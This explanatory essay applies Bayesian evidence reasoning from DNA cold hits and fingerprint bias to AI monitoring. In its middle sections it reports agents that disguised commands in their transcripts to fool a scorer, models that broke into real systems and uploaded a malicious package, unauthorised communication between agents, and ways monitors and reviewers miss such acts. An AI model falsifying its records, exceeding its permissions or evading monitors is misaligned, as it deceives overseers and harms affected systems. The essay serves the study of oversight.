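Puckett's 10% is unusual because his profile was so incomplete. Song, Patil and colleagues (2009), in *Average Probability That a "Cold Hit" in a DNA Database Search Results*, calculated the average probability that a cold hit identifies the wrong person. If everyone in a population of N is equally likely to be the source and the database holds d profiles, this probability is about (N − d)p, where p is now the average chance that two people in the population share a profile. That is about half the probability that someone outside the database also has the profile, because when there is such a person, the two matching people are equally likely to be the source.

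For a rare profile, this agrees with the formula for a single case. In a population of 300 million with 6 million people in the database and an average match probability of one in a trillion, about 1 cold hit in 3,400 would be wrong. The approximation only works when the result is small. Puckett's numbers would give 8.8, which cannot be a probability. Song and colleagues concluded that the chance of error is very small and their results support the use of cold hits, but they stressed that this depends heavily on the markers being independent. Laboratories get tiny match probabilities by multiplying the frequencies of the separate measurements, which is only valid if having one result doesn't make a person more likely to have another.

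Kaye describes how researchers in New Zealand checked this by comparing all 10,907 profiles in the national database with one another, about 59 million pairs. The theoretical match probability for their six markers was about 1 in 50 million, so they should have found about one match, but they found ten. Eight were between twins or brothers, and one came from a man who had given a second sample under another identity. That left one pair of apparently unrelated people, as the theory predicted. The independence assumption was therefore accurate for unrelated people but far off for brothers.

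These calculations also leave out laboratory mistakes. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* argues that ignoring them is especially dangerous when the suspect comes from a database search. In Puckett's case, even a one-in-a-million chance that the laboratory would wrongly declare a match for an innocent person would lower the probability that he was the source from 10% to 5%. If other evidence had put that probability at 50% before the DNA match, the odds that he was the source would still be above 500,000 to 1 with the same error rate. Wrong hits do occur. Clarke mentions a British man, Raymond Easton, whom police arrested after a cold hit although he lived 170 miles from the robbery.

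### From suspects to transcripts

The central argument also applies to AI monitoring, because a reviewer judges one episode, as a jury tries one defendant. If a transcript shows an agent deleting machines 5, 6 and 7 when the user had named 1, 2 and 3, it is equally strong evidence against the agent whether the monitor searched ten other transcripts that day or ten million.

The small gain from clearing others does not carry over to AI monitoring. In the DNA case, exactly one person is the source, so clearing one person makes everyone else slightly more suspect. The number of bad AI episodes is not fixed. A given week might have none or hundreds, and the monitor will return thousands of flags rather than a single match. If episodes go wrong independently of each other, the other transcripts are equally likely to look clean whether or not this one is bad, so clearing them gives a likelihood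 ratio of exactly 1.

Balding and Donnelly analysed a DNA problem with nearly the same structure. Police compare one suspect's profile with samples from many unsolved crimes, and it matches one sample. The suspect's failure to match the other samples is almost no evidence about the crime that did match, because different people may have committed the others. They found that the search still makes the evidence very slightly stronger, but not by enough to matter in practice.

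Clearing other episodes could even make this one look more innocent, because reviewers don't know the base rate of misbehaviour exactly and learn about it from the episodes they examine. If they investigate 200 flags for deleted temporary folders and find an innocent explanation every time, they should worry less about the next one. In the DNA case, clearing other people can only increase suspicion of the person who matched.

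However, one kind of AI investigation does resemble the DNA case. Suppose one of 20 subagents must have deleted jobs from a computing cluster. The culprit certainly left a particular trace in its logs, and each innocent subagent has a 10% chance of having left the same trace. If investigators check one subagent and find the trace, the probability that it is the culprit is 34%. If they also check 15 others and don't find the trace, the probability rises to 71%. This investigation starts from a known harm with a single cause, whereas there may be no misbehaviour to find when a monitor reads ordinary traffic.

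The base rate therefore plays the same role for a flagged episode as the low starting odds play for a cold hit. In the earlier example, a flagged episode had about a 0.9% chance of being misbehaviour. That chance is the same whether the monitor reads a thousand episodes or a billion, because a larger search produces more flags without changing the share that are real. Someone who lowers the 0.9% further because the monitor searched so widely is making the same mistake as the person who gave Puckett 1 chance in 3 million.

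Forgetting the base rate altogether is probably more common. A reviewer who opens a flagged case thinking misbehaviour is as likely as not, and whose own judgement has a likelihood ratio of 18, will end up 95% sure that the agent misbehaved. Starting from the base rate and counting both the flag and the confirmation gives 14%. A company that followed the 1992 rule would make the opposite error. It would discard the flag because it had used it to find the case, count only the confirmation, and arrive at 0.2%.

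Monitors also have much higher error rates than DNA profiles. Puckett's incomplete profile had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 million, compared with 90 for the flag. Laboratories can estimate the chance of a coincidental match from population data on how common a profile is. A monitor's false-alarm rate is more like a laboratory's rate of mistakes, because someone has to measure how the system behaves on real cases.

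The number of episodes searched does matter for some other claims. Suppose a company announces a confirmed case as proof that its agents sometimes misbehave. With the monitor and reviewer from the earlier example, 0.05% of innocent episodes are both flagged and confirmed. A million entirely innocent episodes would therefore produce about 500 confirmations, so having at least one would not prove the company's claim. The 1996 committee was asking whether there is anything to find in the whole collection, and it was right to worry about the size of the search when answering that question.

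Checking a single episode repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, and Anthropic's February monitor could read a long episode many times. If each check had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, an innocent episode checked 100 times would have about a 1% chance of being flagged. Looking for many kinds of misbehaviour at once has the same effect. A company that wants to know how strong the evidence from a flag is should therefore measure false alarms per episode rather than per check, preferably separately for long and short episodes.

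The reviewer's confirmation may still count for less than independent evidence would. Balding and Donnelly compare two trials with the same evidence, a DNA match and a weak eyewitness identification. In one trial the eyewitness led police to the suspect, and in the other a database search did. They argue that both juries should reach the same view, but they assume that the two pieces of evidence are independent. A stranger who matches by coincidence is no more likely than anyone else to resemble the attacker, so a witness who picks him out adds new evidence. The attacker's brother may share both the DNA profile and the face, so a witness who picks him out adds less. Innocent episodes that fool a monitor are often more like the brother, because whatever misled the monitor may also mislead the reviewer.

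Donnelly and Friedman noticed a further problem with evidence gathered after the match. A victim who identifies a man police have already arrested may be responding to the arrest. Donnelly and Friedman thought courts could handle this through ordinary argument, without changing the DNA statistic, because the weakness lies in the identification. A reviewer who opens a case because a monitor flagged it may be responding to the flag, much as the victim may be responding to the arrest.

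## When does a second look at the same episode add evidence, and how much?

After a cold hit, where a database search matches someone's DNA profile to a crime sample, police can take a fresh sample from the suspect and compare it with the crime sample. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, cites this step in archived training material to answer defence lawyers who want courts to account for the database's size. The institute concedes that searching thousands or millions of profiles makes a match more likely. But it argues that the search only gives police grounds to take the new sample, and that the calculation is then "a one-on-one comparison" between that sample and the evidence.

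The institute is right that the size of the search doesn't weaken the match, but the fresh sample isn't the reason. John Puckett's DNA would match the 1972 sample again at the same markers whether he was the source or had matched by coincidence. The second match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that he was the source stays at about 10%.

The fresh sample does help catch laboratory mistakes. If someone had attached Puckett's name to another man's profile, Puckett's fresh sample would almost certainly not match. In the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-million risk of a false match lowered Puckett's probability from 10% to 5%. If that risk came entirely from mix-ups in the database, a matching fresh sample would bring the probability back to 10%, but repeating the same test could not raise it further.

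Testing more markers can expose a coincidental match. Clarke reports that it cleared Raymond Easton, the British man who lived 170 miles from the crime and had matched on six markers, with a random match probability of 1 in 37 million. *UK DNA Mismatch*, Howard's early report on what appears to be the same case, describes a search of 666,000 profiles. After the suspect gave an alibi, police asked for a retest at ten markers, with a match probability of one in a billion.

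Retesting the original six markers would only have repeated the coincidence. If the ten markers included those six, an unrelated man who matched on the six had about a 1 in 27 chance of also matching on the other four (37 million ÷ 1 billion). If Easton had matched on all ten, the other four would have contributed a likelihood ratio of about 27.

### Records that mislead every reader

A person who rereads the transcript is checking the same evidence again. They may find a permission that the monitor overlooked, but not one that was never recorded there.

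Missing context limits how much evidence anyone can get from reading a transcript. Suppose that one innocent episode in a thousand leaves a transcript that looks exactly like misbehaviour because it doesn't show that the AI had permission. Even a perfect reader can't tell these episodes from bad ones, so a transcript of this kind has a likelihood ratio of at most 1,000. If 1 in 10,000 episodes is bad, the probability of misbehaviour given such a transcript can't exceed about 9%, however many people read it.

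Now suppose a reviewer asks the user, who says they never gave permission. If 99% of users who hadn't given permission would say this, and 1% of users who had given it would wrongly say the same, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 99. The probability rises from 9% to about 91%.

Agents can also falsify the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had in some places made one command look like another, always on a small scale. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. A monitor and a reviewer reading such a transcript both see the command the agent appeared to run.

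METR had to delegate much of its own reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did this analysis, had taken part in the unwanted activity, and that METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied. By contrast, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents didn't depend on anyone reading a transcript. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security system detected unusual requests involving login credentials on 19 July, and investigators connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

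### What reruns can add

Another investigation shows how evidence from outside a transcript can overturn a conclusion drawn from reading it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Their written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic initially concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures.

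Members of Congress asked in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) whether Anthropic had done any analysis beyond the transcripts and, if not, why "a transcript-only inference" was strong enough. In a second letter, Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs.

In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers had since looked more closely at the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. They showed separate copies of the model each tool result it had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

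The researchers also reran the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence in front of it. At one point, when they strengthened the signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to the upload only after an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live computer on the public internet. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

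A second model had stopped its attack in the original episode after realising that the target was real. In most reruns it continued, so its original restraint may have been luck. Rereading the transcript could not have revealed this, because the transcript records only one of the ways the episode could have gone.

Anthropic then tested its new monitors, which read the models' reasoning, on the Mythos 5 incident and found that they would have missed it, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The same reasoning had misled the company's own investigators in July. Here it made the agent look better than it was, whereas in the virtual machine example a missing permission would make the agent look worse.

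Reruns have weaknesses too. Edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. When researchers interrupted the model to ask about its actions, the answers depended on how they asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. A rerun is also better evidence about why an agent acted than about what it did the first time, so the best second look depends on what is in doubt:

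| Second look | Mistake it can expose | Mistake it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the transcript | The monitor misread an instruction | The transcript is incomplete or false |
| System logs and changed files | The agent ran a different command from the one recorded | The user gave permission somewhere else |
| Asking the user | Permission is missing from the transcript | The agent misrepresented its reasons |
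| Rerunning the agent | The agent's stated reasons didn't drive its actions | The record of the original actions is false |

### When a reading replaces the flag

Suppose a friend reads a thermometer and tells you it is 31 degrees. Once you have read the same thermometer carefully yourself, your reading *screens off* your friend's report, which means that the report gives you no further evidence about the temperature.

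The same applies to a monitor that works only from the transcript. If T stands for everything in the transcript, then:

P(M | T, F) = P(M | T)

Someone who has taken in the whole transcript and weighed it correctly should therefore reach the same probability of misbehaviour whether or not the monitor flagged it. Their assessment should replace the flag rather than be counted as additional evidence.

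For example, suppose the contents of a transcript are 500 times as probable if the episode was bad as if it was not. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a perfect reader should conclude that the probability of misbehaviour is about 5%. If the reader instead starts from the 0.9% probability after the flag and multiplies the odds by 500, the answer is 82%, which is far too high because whatever triggered the flag has been counted twice. A reader who starts from the flag should first divide the 500 by the flag's own likelihood ratio of 90, so the reading multiplies the odds by only about 5.6.

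In the baseline example, we multiplied the flag's factor of 90 by the reviewer's factor of 18, even though both might have read the same transcript. This can be legitimate because neither read it perfectly. If the monitor tends to miss permissions and the reviewer tends to misunderstand commands, each verdict can contain evidence the other lacks. The flag should keep less weight the more completely the reviewer reads the transcript.

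The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, and a reviewer could easily overlook the one that mattered. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong in a transcript that long should still take the flag seriously and check what triggered it.

If the reviewer sees only a summary, the flag still provides some evidence beyond the reviewer's verdict, because the monitor may have used details that the summary leaves out. But the confirmation may add very little. A summary that lists only the actions that triggered the flag will probably sound bad whether or not the agent had permission, so a reviewer would confirm most flagged episodes either way, and the likelihood ratio of the confirmation would be close to 1.

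### A reviewer who shares the monitor's mistakes

Most real reviews fall between full independence and mere repetition. In the baseline case, 1 in 10,000 episodes is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad episodes and 1% of innocent ones. Suppose the reviewer confirms 95% of the flagged bad episodes but also 40% of the flagged innocent ones, because those are the innocent episodes that look like misbehaviour.

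The monitor still flags 90 bad episodes and 9,999 innocent ones out of a million. The reviewer confirms about 86 of the bad ones and 4,000 of the innocent ones, so only about 2% of the confirmed episodes are bad, compared with 14% under independence. The likelihood ratio of the confirmation falls from 18 to about 2.4. The reviewer's higher hit rate makes little difference, since the share would still be about 2% if the rate were 90% instead of 95%.

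A reviewer can wrongly call 40% of flagged innocent episodes bad and still err on only 5% of innocent episodes overall. Flagged episodes are just 1% of the innocent ones, so the overall rate is 5% if the reviewer errs on 4.6% of the unflagged ones. A company that tested this reviewer on randomly chosen innocent transcripts would measure a rate of about 5% and could easily miss the 40% rate on flagged episodes.

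Repeating a medical test can repeat a false positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* includes data on 1,309 patients who took the same test for bowel cancer twice. The test detects blood in stool, and people can bleed for reasons other than cancer. Among the patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of them (49%) tested positive again. Of the 1,170 patients without cancer who first tested negative, 48 (4%) tested positive the second time.

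The first positive result raised the probability of cancer from 0.8% to 6.5%. If the two results had been independent given the patient's true state, a second positive would have raised it to about 39%. Of the 71 patients with two positive results, 8 (11%) had cancer. The second test still added evidence, but far less than an independent result would have. With only ten cancer cases in the data, these percentages are rough.

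The general formula adds a correction for each group. It uses the *covariance* between the two judges, which here measures how much more often both say "bad" than they would if they were independent. Write b for the base rate, h₁ and h₂ for the monitor's and the reviewer's hit rates, and a₁ and a₂ for their false-alarm rates. These are rates across all bad or all innocent episodes, whether flagged or not. Then:

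P(M | F, H) = b(h₁h₂ + c_bad) / [b(h₁h₂ + c_bad) + (1 − b)(a₁a₂ + c_innocent)]

The biostatistician Pamela Vacek introduced these covariance terms in 1985. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* sets out the same model and follows Dendukuri and Joseph in limiting how large the terms can be. Two judges can't both raise a false alarm more often than the one with the lower false-alarm rate does, so c_innocent can be at most that rate minus a₁a₂. If both covariances are zero, the formula reduces to the independent baseline.

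In the example, the reviewer still calls 90% of bad episodes and 5% of innocent episodes bad overall. The monitor and reviewer both call 85.5% of bad episodes bad (90% × 95%), so c_bad is 0.855 − 0.81 = 0.045. They both call 0.4% of innocent episodes bad (1% × 40%), so c_innocent is 0.004 − 0.0005 = 0.0035. The second covariance is much smaller, but it accounts for nearly all the lost evidence, because it makes joint false alarms eight times as common as they would be if the two judgments were independent.

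Researchers often report the correlation instead, which is the covariance rescaled so that 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, the correlation is 0.5 among bad episodes and 0.16 among innocent ones. The table below varies the correlation among innocent episodes and keeps the reviewer's hit rate on flagged bad episodes at 90%.

| Correlation among innocent episodes | Flagged innocent episodes confirmed | Likelihood ratio of a confirmation | Probability of misbehaviour |
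|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 18 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 5.7 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 3.4 | 3% |
| 0.16 | 40% | 2.3 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 1.3 | 1% |

So when false alarms are rare, a correlation that many researchers would call weak is enough to remove most of a confirmation's value. In the bowel cancer data, the correlation among patients without cancer was 0.48.

### Why flagged cases cannot reveal the dependence

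A company can't measure the dependence from its review records if reviewers see only flagged episodes. Among innocent episodes, dependence is the difference between the rate at which reviewers wrongly confirm flagged episodes and the rate at which they would wrongly call unflagged ones bad. The company has no data on the second rate. It can't measure the first directly either, because it doesn't know which of the confirmed episodes were innocent.

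The formula has seven unknowns: the base rate, two hit rates, two false-alarm rates and two covariances. If the company reviews only flagged episodes, its records give only two independent figures, the share of episodes that the monitor flags and the share of flags that reviewers confirm. Two figures can't determine seven unknowns, so a high confirmation share could mean that the monitor is usually right or that the reviewers make the same mistakes.

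Reviewing every episode would add only one more piece of information, so analysts would still need outside information about at least four of the seven unknowns, according to *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. Assuming the tests are independent removes two of those unknowns. But according to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, that assumption is reasonable only if the tests are based on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a genetic test. A monitor and a reviewer who read the same transcript don't meet that standard, but a monitor that reads the transcript and an investigator who checks the machines come closer.

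*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a way to prove that AI judges share some errors, without knowing the right answers. Pairs of models were asked about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could certify at least 11%. The check can't detect shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum.

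### Several AI models in a row

Shared errors also matter before a human sees the case. In Anthropic's pipeline, Claude models flag transcripts, filter the flags and summarise what is left. Recent measurements suggest that language models often make the same mistakes, so three judgements against an agent are probably weaker evidence than they would be if each stage were independent.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a similar arrangement, in which a cheap model grades text such as essays and chatbot replies and passes uncertain cases to a language model. In the cases where the cheap model was most confident but disagreed with the human graders, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second cheap model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive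 language models repeated the errors too. In some of these cases, the human graders may have been wrong or applied unstated conventions, so the true rate of shared error could be lower.

Adding more judges gives limited protection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about this many independent ones:

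k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide 2.2 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli's corresponding figure for people was 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task.

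A human reviewer may therefore be more independent of an AI monitor than another AI would be, although Kohli measured how alike people are to each other, not how alike people are to models. Forecasting research shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

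Using better models may not make their errors more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

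Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from using a monitor from a different company. In one version of their test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that rate rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates.

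The benefit might be larger for monitors, because their false alarms are much rarer. In the example with false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, correlation accounts for seven-eighths of the joint false alarms. Reducing the correlation by the same proportion that Gorbett and colleagues observed would remove about a quarter of the joint false alarms. None of these studies tested monitors that read agents' transcripts, so this is only a rough guide.

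### Selecting and testing with the same data

Suppose a company gives 10,000 innocent agents random suspicion scores and selects the 100 with the highest scores. If it then uses the same scores to check whether those 100 are unusually suspicious, they will appear to be, with an average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If it gave them new random scores, their average would be close to the overall mean. Using the same data to select cases and then to test them is called *circular analysis*.

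The result that picks out a case can also be evidence about it, provided it is counted only once. The DNA match selected Puckett and also counted as evidence against him, but it counted once, starting from the low odds that applied before the search. It would be circular to give him an even chance of being the culprit because he matched, and then count the match again.

A reviewer can easily do the equivalent with a flag. They open the virtual machine case believing the agent is probably guilty because the monitor flagged it, find the deletion that caused the flag, and treat it as confirmation. To test the flag, they need something the monitor didn't use, such as the user's account of what they had authorised. A closer reading can also help if it reveals something the monitor missed.

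Companies can make the same mistake when they evaluate their monitors. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the improved monitor flags the same incident, that is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. The monitor can still be useful for comparisons. OpenAI ran it on records from a training run and found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. Flagging too much at every stage wouldn't by itself produce that increase.

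The usual safeguard is to test on data that played no part in the selection or tuning. Anthropic did this when it investigated whether extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning. It measured the effect on an evaluation it had held out for this purpose and found that biased reasoning fell.

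## Do forensic examiners judge differently when they know what others concluded?

New evidence is less useful if the person examining it already thinks they know the answer. A reviewer who checks an agent's system logs after reading a flag might see wrongdoing in an entry that would otherwise have looked routine. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that fit one's expectations. They have studied it in forensic science since the early 2000s, mostly among fingerprint examiners. Crime laboratories make a good comparison because they also rely on confirmation, with a second examiner checking a match that the first has declared.

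### How examiners compare fingerprints

A fingerprint from a crime scene is usually incomplete and distorted. The finger may have slipped or the surface may have creased, and the print may cover only about a fifth of the area of a full one. Examiners compare it with a clean print that someone took under controlled conditions, for example during an arrest. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* describes three levels of detail:

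- the overall pattern of the ridges, such as a loop or a whorl
- the points where a single ridge ends or splits, of which a finger may have 75 to 175
- tiny features such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges

The FBI and many other laboratories examine fingerprints in four steps. An examiner first analyses the crime-scene print on its own, deciding which marks are real features of the finger. The examiner then compares it with the known print and evaluates whether the same finger made both. Finally, a second examiner verifies the result. The analysis comes first because the known print is much clearer, and someone who has just seen a ridge split in a clear print may see the same split in a smudge.

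In 2004 the FBI had no fixed definition of how much agreement was enough for a match. A single difference the examiner could not explain ruled out a match, but examiners had to judge for themselves which explanations were good enough.

### A wrong match that four examiners accepted

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations, and the FBI received images of the fingerprints on the bag. The Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes how an FBI supervisor, Terry Green, searched for one of the prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned a ranked list of 20 candidates from the criminal file. Green decided that the fourth was a match and stopped comparing the others. That candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a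 lawyer in Oregon.

John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, verified the match. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, also agreed. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences as well as similarities. One was concerned about several of the differences, but neither had time to finish the comparison.

In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, and the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed outside expert, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Spanish police then matched it to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) recounts that the US government apologised and paid two million dollars in compensation.

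One reason for the mistake is that the two men's fingers really did look alike. According to the *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, ten of the 15 points that Green used to identify Mayfield also helped other examiners to identify Daoud. The resemblance was no accident, because the computer had picked Mayfield out of millions of people for it. A member of the panel that reviewed the case had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had started with a computer search. (He didn't say what share of correct identifications had started that way.)

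As with a cold hit, the size of the search didn't weaken the evidence. But Green's judgement was supposed to add something to the computer's match, and both relied heavily on the same ridge endings and splits. The computer had selected the two prints because they were hard to tell apart, so Green's usual error rate didn't apply to them. Similarly, a reviewer's usual error rate doesn't apply to flagged transcripts.

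Expectation made the mistake worse. Green's other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger, and none was among the seven features Green had marked for the computer search. After he saw Mayfield's print, he also changed his reading of five of those seven to fit it better, although four of the five had been right the first time. The Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning because Green used Mayfield's print to decide what the crime-scene print showed, then counted the agreement between them as evidence.

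It is much less clear whether Massey's verification failed because he knew Green's conclusion. The FBI asked a panel of seven experts to review the case, and they thought this knowledge had tainted the later examinations. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer* quotes the panel's final report: "To disagree was not an expected response."

The Inspector General's investigators were not convinced. Massey had declined to speak to them and had left no notes, but colleagues said he would not let another examiner's conclusion influence him. He had also waited for the original inked prints before deciding. The investigators thought it significant that Moses had made the same mistake, although he had no FBI colleagues to please. But Moses knew what the FBI had concluded, and he later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

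Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review, which was separate from the formal verification. He also said that he had not had to resolve any disputes between examiners and verifiers since becoming unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This may mean that the first examiners were very careful, or that the verifiers rarely objected.

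Information the laboratory learned later also had an effect. It didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim when it declared the match, but by the time the Spanish police objected, it knew this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that his staff might have revisited the match more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

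Nobody can tell from this case alone whether Massey would have reached the same conclusion without knowing Green's, because the resemblance between the prints and his knowledge of the earlier match both favoured it. An experiment can separate the two influences by keeping the prints the same and changing only what the examiner knows.

### What happened when experts saw their own cases again

In 2004 the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror proposed such an experiment to David Charlton, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory in Britain. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain that experts would not change their decisions and urged Dror not to waste his time, but they ran the experiment anyway.

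*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years of experience. They had agreed that they might be tested at some point in the following year, but did not know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The pair actually came from a real investigation, and the same examiner had declared it a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

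The researchers told the examiners to ignore the background and judge only the prints, and gave them as much time as they wanted. Only one examiner called the pair a match again. Three said it was definitely not a match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment had no control group of examiners who saw their old cases again without the story, and examiners sometimes change their minds anyway. Kassin and colleagues cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing, at least four would change in about one in 2,000 such experiments. Even if these prints were so difficult that the chance was 30%, at least four would change in only about 3% of experiments. So the story very probably affected their decisions.

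But the story was unusually powerful because it amounted to telling the examiners the answer. In real cases, examiners are hardly ever told that the match in front of them is a famous mistake. So although the experiment is good evidence that experts can be swayed, it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, used more ordinary information and added a control. They gave each of six experts eight pairs of prints that the same expert had judged before. Four pairs came with no background. The other four came with a detail that pointed away from the earlier decision, for example that the suspect had confessed, or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. Charlton (2011), in *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?*, his doctoral thesis, lists every decision:

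| Earlier decision | Background information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Suggested no match | 4 of 12 |
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| No match | Suggested a match | 0 of 12 |
| No match | None | 1 of 12 |

The experts changed four of the 24 decisions that came with background information (about 17%) and two of the 24 that came without it. This difference could be due to chance. If the information had no effect and the six changes fell at random among the 48 decisions, at least four would fall in the group with information about a third of the time. One expert also made three of the six changes.

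The third row is the most relevant to how a flag affects a reviewer. In twelve trials, information that pointed to guilt never led an examiner to change an earlier "no match" to a match. But that is too few trials to be very reassuring. If such information caused a false match in 20% of cases, an experiment of this size would still show none about 7% of the time.

### Testing the verification step

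These experts thought they were judging cases for the first time, but a verifier, like the reviewer of a flag, already knows another judge's conclusion. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested this situation with 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students untrained in the task. Everyone judged the same six pairs of prints.

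The researchers divided the specialists into three groups. Sixteen received a worksheet supposedly from an internationally recognised expert, with an official report of that expert's conclusions. Twelve received conclusions supposedly from an ordinary trained examiner. The remaining 15 saw only the prints. The researchers divided the students in the same way.

The earlier conclusions influenced both specialists and students, but the students more. The students made 46 errors and the specialists made four, although there were only twice as many students. The bias made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match, which people worried about false matches might not expect. *A biased opinion*, which reviews this research before reporting a new experiment, explains that the specialists answered "inconclusive" much more often when the earlier examiner had been similarly cautious.

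An earlier pilot study by Langenburg, which *A biased opinion* also describes, found a similar asymmetry. Six experts judged 30 comparisons and then verified one another's decisions, knowing what each decision was and who had made it. The verifiers caught all nine false matches but repeated all six wrong exclusions. With only nine false matches, the true share that verifiers would miss could still be more than a quarter.

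Fingerprint examiners have a strong reason to avoid false matches, which can send innocent people to prison, and they make them less often than they miss true matches, even when they haven't been told what anyone else concluded. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dusting for Fingerprints*, Tangen and his co-authors gave 37 qualified experts simulated crime-scene prints. The experts correctly matched about 92% of the prints that came from the "criminal" and wrongly matched 0.68% of the similar prints from innocent people. They were therefore about 135 times as likely to declare a match when the print was the criminal's, a likelihood ratio of 135. Because the false-match rate is so low, even a small increase would make a match much weaker evidence. If knowing an earlier conclusion raised the rate to 2%, experts would still look very accurate, but the likelihood ratio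 would fall to about 46.

Knowing what colleagues think can also affect decisions made before examiners compare prints. *A biased opinion* cites an experiment in which 24 experts decided whether a crime-scene print was good enough to use. Their answers depended partly on what other analysts had decided, although the quality of the print was the same.

### Ambiguous evidence

Both of the 2006 experiments suggest that examiners are most easily swayed when the prints are hard to judge. In the second, five of the six changed decisions involved pairs that independent experts had rated as difficult. Studies of students show the pattern more clearly because researchers can run many more trials.

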